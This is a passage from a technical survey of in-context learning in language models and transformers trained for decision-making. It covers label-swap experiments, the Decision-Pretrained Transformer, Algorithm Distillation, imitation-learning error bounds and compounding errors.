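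It is much less clear whether large language models do this. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, 2023) point out that the constructions show what a transformer could compute with the right weights, and that the supporting experiments train networks on the same kind of problem they are tested on. Language models learn from ordinary text. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) notes that the constructions also rely on linear attention and on tokens that contain both an input and its answer. In a text prompt, a situation and an action are spread over many tokens.

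Shen and colleagues then compared the construction of von Oswald and colleagues with a real model, LLaMA-7B. The construction needs over 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and far fewer are in LLaMA-7B. This argument is weak, because the zeros depend on the choice of coordinates, and a rotation would fill them in without changing the computation. Their argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when the researchers reordered eight examples. Fine-tuning the model on examples also changed its predictions differently from putting the same examples in the prompt. These results count against an exact equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent. An approximate form of gradient descent that gives some examples more weight than others could still be consistent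 with them, and Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

### Recognising a task and learning one

A simpler question is whether language models learn new mappings from a prompt at all, whatever the mechanism. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate two abilities. *Task recognition* means working out from the inputs and the labels which familiar task the prompt contains, and then relying on prior knowledge. *Task learning* means picking up the mapping from inputs to labels. In recognition, it makes no difference which label goes with which input, so

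p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

This can be tested by breaking the pairing and seeing whether accuracy falls. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) had already done this with six language models on 26 datasets, putting 16 examples in the prompt and replacing the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J kept 97% of its gain from the examples on multiple choice, although its performance on classification fell by nearly 10%. Other changes often lowered accuracy more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself.

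On this evidence, the examples mostly show the model what kind of question to expect and what the possible answers are. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) responded in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They swapped the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and the reverse, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model would keep its accuracy if it ignored the swap and fall below 50% if it followed it. Small models barely changed, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, where following the swap perfectly would have given 9.7%. Large models also did nearly as well with "foo" and "bar" as with meaningful labels, while small ones lost much more accuracy.

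Pan and colleagues reconcile the two results. With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of model size or number of examples. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters did about 10 points better than guessing after eight examples. With arbitrary numbers as labels, which the model can only learn from the pairs, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their accuracy with normal labels. Min and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models with at most 13 billion parameters, which rely mostly on recognition. Pan and colleagues caution that a model that seems to learn a new mapping may still be translating it into a concept from training, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

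Following swapped labels is harder than learning neutral ones, because the model has to override what the words mean. Wei and colleagues scored answers against the original labels, so a model that follows swapped labels should score below 50%. The original GPT-3 never fell clearly below that level. Training models to follow instructions made the problem worse. Google's PaLM went as low as 31%, but its instruction-trained version stayed at or above 50%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary labels restored models' ability to follow swapped ones, even though the extra training contained no swapped labels.

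Later work supports the pull of prior knowledge more firmly than the link with size:

- *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the main finding in other model families, with and without instruction training.
- Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, filled the context with examples and still found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with normal ones.
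- Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model eight swapped examples. It followed the swap on 52.6% of film-review sentences, so it was more or less undecided. Eight examples may simply be too few.
- *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including one with 1.2 billion parameters, learned swapped labels on tasks where the answer depends on a passage in the prompt. This does not fit a strict size threshold.
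- *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) needed many more examples to make a model swap labels than to make it adopt a persona. That is what the Bayesian account predicts if swapped labels are rare in training.

Wrong labels also harm recent systems. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested commercial models that choose from a list of options. Bodner gave 30% of a pool of examples a wrong but plausible label, and each prompt contained the labelled examples from the pool that were most similar to the input. One model, Jev, lost 7.0 points, and six others lost 12.6 on average. In a separate experiment, Jev lost 13.1 fewer points when the affected examples were deleted than when they were mislabelled, so the wrong labels misled the model as well as depriving it of information. Min and colleagues chose their examples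 at random, whereas Bodner's closely resemble the input, which makes the model more likely to copy their labels.

Yang and colleagues looked for the two abilities inside models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. A head scores highly for recognition if its output lies along the directions that represent the candidate labels, and highly for learning if it favours the correct label over the others. Few heads scored highly for both. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for recognition but only in the top 50% for learning, which suggests that copying mainly helps the model identify the possible answers. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

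In an imitation prompt, the label is the demonstrator's action. If the model only recognises the task, it solves the grid in its own way, and changing the recorded moves should make little difference. This would go unnoticed whenever the model's default approach suits the task. *JEDI* addresses the same problem in robot control, where the current camera image already reveals most of what comes next, so a network can predict well without using the demonstrations. Its training therefore requires predictions to get worse when the researchers swap in the wrong demonstrations. Some of these show a different task in the same scene, so the network has to identify the task. Others show the same task done in a different order or with a different grip, so it also has to follow the particular demonstrator.

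### Using a world built from the prompt

In all these experiments, an example is a question with its answer. An agent has a harder job because it must work out from its observations how an unfamiliar environment is arranged, then act on that. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) studies whether demonstrations help with this.

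Matsutani and colleagues' main task uses a hidden grid, for example four by four, with a different fruit in each cell. The model first sees a walk through the grid, written as a list of 48 to 80 fruits, each a neighbour of the one before. It then sees six pairs such as "lime, fig", where the second fruit is two cells to the right of the first, and has to complete a seventh pair. Lepori and colleagues had found earlier in 2026 that language models fail at this, even though the models' hidden states reflect the layout. Matsutani and colleagues placed up to 32 solved problems before the question. Each had its own walk, pairs and answer, and the fruits were in different cells, so the model could not copy an answer from an earlier problem.

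The demonstrations improved accuracy in all nine models the researchers tested. GPT-6.1-Terra, answering without written reasoning, got more than 80% right with 32 demonstrations. The demonstrations helped even when their grids had a different shape from the one in the question. But when the researchers replaced the answers in the demonstrations with random fruits, accuracy dropped substantially, unlike in Min and colleagues' experiments.

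To find out why, Matsutani and colleagues used a *linear probe*, a simple formula trained to read a property off the hidden states. It projected each fruit's hidden state onto a plane and predicted that fruits close together on the plane were neighbours in the grid. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.78 in a middle layer of Qwen3-4B without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. So the model had a rough map of the grid either way, but the map's position within the hidden states changed. The planes for 0 and 16 demonstrations had an overlap of 0.34, where 1 means the same plane and 0 means perpendicular planes. The overlap between the planes for 16 and 32 was 0.83. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations move the map to where later layers can use it.

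A map that can be read from the network may not affect its answer, so they also tried to erase the map. For comparison, they erased the same amount of information in random directions. The numbers below show how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell for Qwen3-4B on the four-by-four grid.

| Demonstrations | Map erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.117 | 0.221 |
| 16 | 0.106 | 0.052 |

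Erasing the map did about half as much damage as erasing random directions when the prompt had no demonstrations, and about twice as much when it had 16. Demonstrations increased the relative damage from erasing the map in all 15 combinations of three models and five grids, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations make the model rely more on the map.

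The table supports a weaker conclusion. The damage from erasing the map hardly changed when the model had demonstrations. Most of the shift came from the random directions, because erasing them did less damage once the model had demonstrations. In seven of the 15 combinations, erasing the map also did less damage with demonstrations than without. A fall of 0.106 means that the correct answer lost only about 10% of its probability. The true effect may be larger, because a new probe could still find part of the map after the erasure.

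Models can also improve without using a map. In the four-by-four grid, the six pairs and the question use up 13 of the 16 fruits, and the answer is always one of the other three. Demonstrations teach models to choose from those three. Shuffling the walk in the question destroys the information about the layout, but it hardly reduced the accuracy of the Qwen3 models with demonstrations. Stronger commercial models lost clearly more accuracy. With demonstrations, models also picked the right fruit from the three more often than the one time in three expected by chance. Matsutani and colleagues accept that elimination accounts for a large part of the gain, but not all of it.

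They then tried the same kind of prompt on more practical tasks, with Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models:

- ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. The demonstrations were solved puzzles with other rules.
- Mind2Web asks for the next action on a web page, such as which button to click. The demonstrations came from other websites.
- In the Othello task, the model sees a list of moves, without being told what game it is, and has to name a legal next move. The demonstrations came from other positions.

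More demonstrations improved the results on all four benchmarks. This is encouraging for coverage, because the demonstrations did not include the rule, website or position being tested. However, the scoring was lenient. On ARC-AGI, the models rarely got a whole grid right, so the score counts individual cells, and copying the input scores 51% on the first version and 57% on the second. In Othello, any legal move counts as correct, even a bad one, and a random empty square is legal 41% of the time. The researchers did not repeat the erasure experiment on these tasks, so the gains may come as much from format and shortcuts as from better use of the observations. The web test also supplied the correct earlier actions at every step, so the model's own mistakes never entered its context.

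## Training a transformer to decide from context

General language models learn to use the examples in a prompt as a by-product of predicting text. Some researchers instead train a transformer specifically to make decisions from a record in its context. They still use supervised prediction, but construct the data so that the right answer depends on the record. Because they choose the tasks, they know what prior the network should have and can work out what an ideal network would do.

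In most of this work, the records contain rewards, and the actions the network learns to predict come from an optimiser. The results therefore show that supervised prediction can produce a network that turns a record into a good policy, but not that the network could do this from demonstrations alone, without rewards.

### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT. Their simplest test is a bandit problem with five options, called arms. A program builds each training example in three steps, and the network then learns from it:

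1. Sample a task. The program draws an average payoff between 0 and 1 for each arm.
2. Collect a context. It chooses arms at random up to 500 times and records each choice with its reward, which is the arm's average payoff plus noise. Some contexts favour one arm heavily, and it need not be a good one.
3. Label the context. The program knows the averages, so it can look up the best arm, a*.
4. Train the network. The network reads the context D and assigns each arm a probability M(a | D). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log M(a* | D).

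In tasks with more than one state, the example also includes a query state s, and the label is a*, the best action in s. The full loss sums −log M(a* | s, D_j) over j, where D_j is the first j records, so the network learns to answer whether it has seen one record or 500.

This training teaches the network to predict what somebody who knew the task would do, whereas behaviour cloning would teach it to predict the actions in the record, which may be random. The weights stay fixed after training. Lee and colleagues then either give the network a finished record and take its most likely action, or start with an empty context, sample an action, add the result to the context and repeat.

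### Why the ideal result is posterior sampling

The best predictor under this loss is the true probability of the label given the context, as in next-token prediction. If π*_τ is the best policy in task τ, then

M(a | s, D) = Σ_τ p(τ | D) π*_τ(a | s)

This is the posterior-weighted policy with tasks in place of demonstrators. Sampling an action from it is the same as drawing a task from the posterior and taking the best action in that task. This procedure is called *posterior sampling*, or *Thompson sampling* in bandit problems, after a 1933 paper by William Thompson. In a bandit, it chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is best.

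For example, suppose there are two slot machines and two equally likely tasks. In task L, the left machine pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.4. In task R, the probabilities are swapped. The context shows one pull of the left machine, which paid nothing. That happens with probability 0.2 in task L and 0.6 in task R, so the posterior probability of L is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. The ideal network pulls left with probability 0.25 and right with probability 0.75.

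This explains how a network can explore without being trained to explore. It occasionally pulls a machine that might still be the best, which provides more evidence about that machine. As the evidence builds up, the posterior settles on one task and the network stops exploring.

The evidence comes from a different place than it does in imitation. When a predictor infers a demonstrator, the environment's responses cancel and the choices carry all the information. Here the choices cancel:

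p(τ | D) ∝ p(τ) ∏ P_τ(rᵢ, s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The program that filled the context did not use its knowledge of the task to choose actions, so it would have chosen the same way in every task. Lee and colleagues call such contexts *compliant*. They prove that any two compliant ways of filling the contexts lead to the same ideal network, provided that they can produce the same records.

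Expert demonstrations are not compliant. If the person at the slot machines knows which one pays more and always pulls it, a single pull on the left is enough to show that the task is L, even with the reward hidden. A network trained on random contexts would ignore that pull and stay at 0.5. So a DPT can learn from a demonstrator's choices only if its training contexts included choices by somebody who knew the task. Lee and colleagues trained a second network on contexts with varying shares of best actions, and it outperformed the original network on new contexts of that kind. Those contexts also contained rewards, so the experiment does not show how well the network would have done from the choices alone.

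When an episode has many steps, posterior sampling draws one task at the start and follows that task's best policy to the end. A network that drew a new task at every step might walk towards one possible goal and then turn back towards another. The main theorem assumes a modified form of training that prevents this, in which the network also sees a series of other states, each labelled with the best action there. When the network acts, its own earlier moves take the place of these labels, so a first step towards one goal makes it more likely to continue that way. If the network fits the training distribution exactly, its trajectories have the same distribution as those of posterior sampling.

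The theorem allows Lee and colleagues to carry over known regret guarantees. Over K episodes, the expected regret is at most of order

C · H^(3/2) · S · √(AK)

up to logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. C limits how much more common any task can be at test time than in training. Because √K grows more slowly than K, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

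The experiments used the simpler training, without the extra labelled states. On new five-armed bandits, the network matched both Thompson sampling and UCB, an algorithm that picks the arm with the highest plausible payoff. In Dark Room, an agent has 100 steps in a 10-by-10 grid and earns 1 for each step it spends on an invisible goal. Given records of random movement with an average return of 1.1, the network averaged a return of 61.5 on 20 goals absent from training. If the record contained a visit to the goal, the network went straight there.

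The network can also outperform the algorithm that generated its training contexts. In a *linear bandit*, each arm's payoff is a weighted sum of the arm's features, with unknown weights. Lee and colleagues generated the contexts with a version of Thompson sampling that did not use this structure. The trained network had much lower regret than that algorithm and came close to LinUCB, which is given the features in advance. The network outperformed Thompson sampling because its training labels identified the best arm, which was not available to the algorithm.

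Such labels require somebody to solve every training task first. Lee and colleagues relaxed this requirement by training a reinforcement learning agent separately on each of 80 Dark Room tasks and using its actions as labels, which worked about as well. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) likewise takes its labels from the final policy of a reinforcement learning run. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues applied the method on a larger scale in *Vintix II* (2026), training one agent on hundreds of tasks from different domains, and report clear gains on held-out tasks.

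### Algorithm Distillation

Algorithm Distillation imitates an algorithm while that algorithm is still learning. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran a reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved each run from the first clumsy episode to the last. They call such a record of observations, actions and rewards a *learning history*. They then trained a transformer to predict every action from the history before it, by minimising

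−Σ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

over all steps and tasks. Here h stretches back over many episodes. In effect, this is behaviour cloning with a very long context.

Suppose that in a history from Dark Room, the agent wanders for nine episodes and happens to find the goal in the tenth. The algorithm then updates its weights, so the agent heads toward the goal a little more often in the eleventh. A network that receives only the current episode cannot infer how far learning has progressed, so its best prediction is a blend of early and late behaviour. If the context includes the earlier episodes, the network can infer how good the agent has become and where it found the reward. To predict the eleventh episode accurately, it has to predict the policy after the update, which differs from the policy that produced the earlier episodes. A network that does this well throughout the history has learned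 both the final policy and how the algorithm improves on earlier ones.

At test time the context starts empty and fills with the network's own attempts, so each new episode should look like the next stage of a learning run.

For comparison, Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of network only on expert trajectories, with rewards still included. On a ten-armed bandit, it did much worse than Algorithm Distillation, both on familiar tasks and on those with the good arms in unfamiliar positions. Training on demonstrations alone could have the same problem, because an expert who already knows the best arm never shows how to look for it.

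Laskin and colleagues also found that their network needed less experience to improve than the algorithm it had learned from. This may be partly because the training histories were sub-sampled, as Lee and colleagues describe them. If a history skips parts of the learning process, the network learns to improve in larger steps.

Algorithm Distillation predicts a policy somewhat better than the one in its context, so a record of random behaviour leads to only a modest improvement, whereas a DPT predicts the best action directly. In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues trained both methods on data from the same reinforcement learning runs, and the DPT did better.

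### How much data the imitation needs

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) analyses both methods together. A *context algorithm* produces the records, an *expert algorithm* supplies the action labels, and the network learns to predict the labels. With enough data, the network imitates the expert's average behaviour given only the information in the context. In Algorithm Distillation the two algorithms are the same, so the network imitates the context algorithm. In a DPT the expert knows the task but the network does not, so imitating the expert's average behaviour amounts to Thompson sampling.

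The main theorem limits the difference in performance between the network and the algorithm that it imitates. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|J(network) − J(imitated)| ≤ c · T² · √R · ( √( log(N·T/δ) / n ) + √ε )

- J is the expected total reward over T steps, averaged over tasks.
- n is the number of training trajectories. Four times as many trajectories roughly halve the part of the error that depends on data.
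- N is the *covering number*, which counts the meaningfully different algorithms that the network could represent with different weights. A more flexible network needs more data, but only in proportion to log N.
- ε measures how far the best possible weights are from reproducing the imitated algorithm. More data does not reduce it.
- δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and c is a constant.
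- R is the *distribution ratio* between the imitated algorithm and the one that supplied the contexts.

The last term matters most for imitation. Its definition is

R = E[ ∏ₜ imitated(aₜ | Dₜ₋₁, sₜ) / context(aₜ | Dₜ₋₁, sₜ) ]

where the average is over trajectories that the imitated algorithm produces. At each step, the fraction compares how likely the two algorithms were to choose the action. For example, suppose the contexts come from random choices between two arms, while the imitated algorithm always has a definite choice. Every fraction is then 1/0.5 = 2, so R = 2^T. That is 1,024 after ten steps and about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ after 200.

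The bound depends on R because the network learns to predict well only after the kinds of history that appear in training. When it acts, its histories resemble those of the imitated algorithm, which random choices may almost never produce. In Algorithm Distillation, R is 1 because the algorithm that generates the training histories is also the one the network imitates, but a poor source algorithm then leads to a poor network, however many trajectories it trains on. A DPT can learn Thompson sampling from poor contexts, but it may need far more of them.

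Lin and colleagues suggest adding trajectories from the imitated algorithm, or a similar one, to the training contexts. If half the trajectories come from the imitated algorithm itself, R cannot exceed 2. In their DPT experiment, half the contexts came from random choices and half from Thompson sampling. However, researchers who can already run the imitated algorithm have less need for a network that imitates it.

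For a DPT on linear bandits, the regret bound is of order

d√T · log(Td) + √R · T² · √( log(N·T/δ) / n )

where d is the number of features. The first part is the regret of Thompson sampling itself and the second is the cost of imitating it imperfectly.

Lin and colleagues also prove that weights exist with which a transformer can closely approximate LinUCB and Thompson sampling on linear bandits, and reproduce UCB-VI, which handles environments with a finite number of states. The proofs for LinUCB and UCB-VI use slightly randomised versions of the algorithms. LinUCB estimates the feature weights by ridge regression, adds a bonus to arms with uncertain payoffs and picks the arm with the highest total. To approximate it, the transformer's layers carry out a fast form of gradient descent on the regression problem, and the number of layers grows roughly with √T. Like the gradient descent constructions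 for simpler problems, these proofs do not show that training finds the transformer weights.

The bound is also very loose. With the paper's estimate of N for LinUCB, the number of trajectories needed for any non-trivial guarantee grows roughly as T^5.5. In practice, a small transformer trained on 100,000 LinUCB trajectories of 200 steps performed about as well as LinUCB. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding what makes imitation hard than for predicting how much data it takes.

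In the DPT experiment, the network's regret matched Thompson sampling's, although UCB did better on the same bandits. The network had learned only to predict labels, whereas one trained to maximise reward might have moved towards UCB. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues found that their networks did badly when the reward distribution shifted or the run was longer than in training. Lee and colleagues had found their bandit network robust to a change in the amount of noise, which is a milder shift.

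### Contexts that the model creates itself

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, argue that earlier work left the mismatch between training and test contexts unsolved. A fixed rule f chooses the actions in the context during training, whereas the network chooses them during use. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the network fits the training distribution exactly. In the bound of Lin and colleagues, the mismatch appears as a factor that can grow exponentially with T.

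To fix this, they train the network partly on contexts it has created itself. In one experiment, they trained for 50 rounds on contexts from f. For the remaining 80 rounds, only a third of the contexts came from f, and the current network produced the rest by acting in simulated tasks. The label was always the best action. Mixing in the network's own contexts worked better than using f for all 130 rounds. The mixture changes which histories a real network, with limited data, learns to handle accurately. It doesn't change the ideal network, because the best prediction after a given history is the same however often that history occurs.

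The remedy needs a simulator and a way to compute the best action in every simulated task. Wang and colleagues therefore study problems in which actions do not affect later states, such as bandits, pricing and deciding how much stock to order. Recorded demonstrations usually offer neither, because the demonstrator is not available to show what they would have done after the network's mistakes.

They also show that posterior sampling depends on the choice of loss. When actions are numbers, such as prices, researchers often minimise the squared error instead of the cross-entropy. The ideal network then outputs the average of the possible best actions, and this can stop it from learning.

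Suppose a shop's daily sales at price p are either 10 − p or 18 − 3p, with equal probability. The best price is 5 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the network charges the average, 4. At that price the shop sells 6 items in both cases, so the sales don't reveal which formula is right. The network keeps charging 4 and loses 1 or 3 in revenue every day. Posterior sampling would charge 3 or 5, and the sales would soon show which formula was right.

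Wang and colleagues prove that such cases exist for pricing and for linear bandits, with regret that grows in proportion to T, but they never saw this in their experiments. They argue that this is because a trained network differs from the ideal predictor by some error, which makes it try slightly different actions, and these are enough to reveal the task.

Over 100 steps, their networks had lower regret than the standard algorithms on all four types of problem tested. Part of the advantage came from training on the same distribution of tasks, which gave the networks prior knowledge that the standard algorithms lacked. The networks also explored less, which helps in a short run.

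### Preferences in place of rewards

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rewards in the context with preferences. In one version, the context lists two possible actions at each step and marks the preferred one. In the other, it contains two whole trajectories and marks the better one.

They begin with a DPT whose contexts contain preferences but whose training labels are still the best actions. They then remove those labels too. For step-by-step preferences, their method, In-Context Preference Optimization (ICPO), trains the network T to maximise

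log σ( β · [ log T(a⁺ | s, D) − λ log T(a⁻ | s, D) ] )

Here a⁺ is the preferred action, a⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The network learns to make preferred actions more likely than rejected ones. The constant λ is less than 1, so raising the probability of the preferred action counts for more than lowering that of the rejected one. Otherwise the network could reduce the loss by spreading its probability over other bad actions.

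When the preferences compare whole trajectories, they train a second network to estimate a reward for each step, so that the preferred trajectory has the higher total. They then add these estimates to the contexts in place of observed rewards and use the method of *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026), which requires rewards.

In Dark Room, an ordinary DPT with rewards and best-action labels generally did best. The preference methods matched it when the context came from a good policy, and ICPO did about as well as the version with best-action labels. ICPO beat the DPT on a task where a simulated robot arm has to reach a target. Preferences between whole trajectories gave weaker results, but on the robot task they still did better than a reinforcement learning agent trained from scratch for 1,000 episodes.

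Dong and colleagues call the method reward-free because the network is never given a reward, but they used a hidden reward to generate the preferences. For step-by-step preferences, they compared how much reward each action would lead to if the best policy took over afterwards. These preferences can contain more information than the rewards they replace. In Dark Room, for example, a preference can indicate the direction of the goal from anywhere in the grid, whereas the reward is 0 until the agent reaches the goal.

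Another weakness of the robot result is that the arm's observations include the target position, according to the paper's description of the task, so a network could in principle reach the target without using the preferences. The experiments show that a network can learn to use comparisons in its context, but people's preferences would be less informative than the comparisons used there. A demonstration also gives less information than a comparison because it shows the chosen action without a rejected alternative.

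### Tests for posterior sampling

The proof that a DPT performs posterior sampling assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly. Chen and colleagues tested whether trained networks sample from the posterior by checking two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet. They ran the tests on Gaussian bandits (payoffs with bell-shaped noise), Bernoulli bandits (payoffs of 0 or 1) and linear bandits.

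*Sufficient-statistic invariance* requires that contexts with the same relevant information lead to the same action probabilities. In a Gaussian or Bernoulli bandit, the relevant information is how many times each arm appears and its total reward. A posterior sampler would have the same action probabilities whether an arm gave rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 or gave 0.5 three times.

Chen and colleagues changed contexts in two ways that preserve this information. They sorted the records from lowest to highest reward, and, except in Bernoulli bandits, they replaced each arm's rewards with that arm's average reward plus noise that cancels out. They then checked, across 5,000 tasks, whether the average probability of each action had changed.

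The other condition is the martingale property. Falck and colleagues tested it by having language models extend a context with their own predictions. A DPT cannot do this by itself because it predicts actions but not rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best arm and its reward, and GDPT predicts the next choice and reward in records of Thompson sampling.

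All three networks failed every test of invariance, at every context length. DPT′ also failed every martingale test, and GDPT passed only two, both on Bernoulli bandits. Yet on Gaussian bandits GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, so a network that is not a posterior sampler can still perform like one.

Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the records could not affect them. Sorting the records then made no difference, but the networks still failed the other tests, so sensitivity to order was not the main cause.

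The martingale failures of DPT′ are weaker evidence than they appear, because even a perfect DPT′ network would generally fail. The network learns to predict the reward of the best arm, so when it generates data, it gives whichever arm it picks the rewards predicted for the best arm. In the slot-machine example, a perfect network gives the left machine a probability of 0.25 after one pull that pays nothing. After one more pull generated this way, the average probability would be about 0.246, when it should still be 0.25. This objection does not apply to the tests of invariance or to GDPT, which learns from actual choices and their rewards.

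The tests also give little information about the size of the deviations. With 5,000 samples, even a small systematic change produces an extremely low p-value, and many in the paper are below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The networks were small, with four layers, so larger ones might come closer to exact posterior sampling. But the results rule out exact posterior sampling in these networks, so low regret in an experiment does not mean that the guarantees Lee and colleagues proved for an ideal network apply to a trained one.

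## How small errors grow when the model acts

Distribution shift can turn one small mistake into a long run of errors. The mistake can put the model in a situation the demonstrator never encountered. With no example of what to do there, the model is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in the demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp.

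Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose an episode has T steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Let ε be the imitator's average error rate in situations from the demonstrator's own episodes, where an error is any choice that differs from the demonstrator's. Then

J(demonstrator) − J(imitator) ≤ T²ε

The idea of the proof is to follow the imitator up to its first error. Until then it has acted as the demonstrator would, so it is still in familiar situations, and the chance that its first error comes at step t is at most εₜ, the error rate at that step. In the worst case it earns nothing from then on, which costs it at most T − t + 1. The expected loss is therefore at most

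Σ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ εₜ = T · Tε

One factor of T is there because the imitator can make a mistake at any of the T steps, and the other because a single mistake can hurt its performance on all the steps that remain.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that no better bound holds in general. Suppose an imitator makes a fatal first move in 10% of 100-step episodes and otherwise matches the demonstrator. Its average error rate is 0.1%, but it loses 10 of the 100 available rewards on average, which is exactly T²ε.

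### A 1% error rate over 100 steps

Now suppose the errors are spread evenly, with a 1% chance at every step. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the model recovers immediately after each error, an average of one step in the 100-step episode is wrong. If it never recovers, every step from the first error onwards is wrong, and the average rises to about 37 steps.

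| Steps in the episode | Chance of no error | Wrong steps if it recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 901 |

If the model never recovers from an error, going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of wrong steps by about 70. Many tasks allow some recovery. Ross and colleagues reprint a formula from earlier work by Kääriäinen for a predictor that takes its own last output as input. An error makes that predictor's following outputs wrong too, until a second error happens to correct them. The formula gives about 29 wrong outputs in this example.

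Errors are easier to recover from in the LMAct grid. A step in the wrong direction adds two moves, the step itself and the step back, so on a nine-move route the model can make eight such errors and still reach the target within the 25-move limit. This assumes that the model can find the way back from a square that none of the demonstrated routes crossed.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to make the more hopeful point that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. If a single error ruins the task, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693.

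### When the growth disappears

Ross and Bagnell take the error ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra instead analyse how small the error becomes when behaviour cloning minimises log loss on n recorded episodes, and they find that much of the growth with T disappears.

A simple version of the argument starts from L, the imitator's total log loss over one of the demonstrator's episodes, which is the sum of −log π(aₜ | sₜ) over its steps. Suppose the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same situation. The imitator then makes the demonstrator's choices throughout an episode with probability at least e^(−E[L]), which is at least 1 − E[L]. If returns lie between 0 and R, it follows that

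J(demonstrator) − J(imitator) ≤ R · E[L]

T does not appear here, but L is a sum over T steps and could grow with it. Foster and colleagues use a different measure of the distance between the two policies' episodes, and prove that training keeps this distance small. Their bound for such a demonstrator is of order

R · log(|Π|/δ) / n

where Π is the set of policies that the network can represent and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The bound does not grow with T because longer episodes also contain more recorded choices to learn from. If episodes become ten times longer, the error rate per step becomes about ten times smaller.

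The result rests on several assumptions:

- Π contains the demonstrator's policy.
- The network uses the same weights at every step, so log|Π| does not grow with T.
- R does not grow with T either, as when the only reward is 1 for reaching a target. If every step can earn a reward, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T, which is still better than T².
- If the demonstrator chooses at random, the gap can shrink more slowly, roughly as 1/√n instead of 1/n.

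This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. An imitator with a fixed 1% error rate over 100 steps has a total log loss of about 1, and at that level the inequality does not rule out losing everything. Foster and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, training does not leave the error rate fixed as episodes get longer, and asking the demonstrator for help during training brings no general improvement.

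Continuous actions are harder to imitate than discrete ones, because an imitator can learn to choose "left" every time the demonstrator does but can't match the force of a grip exactly. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning in Continuous Action Spaces*, cite proofs that errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in benign systems. A language model that writes its moves as words avoids this particular problem.

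### When the demonstrator's policy is too complicated to copy

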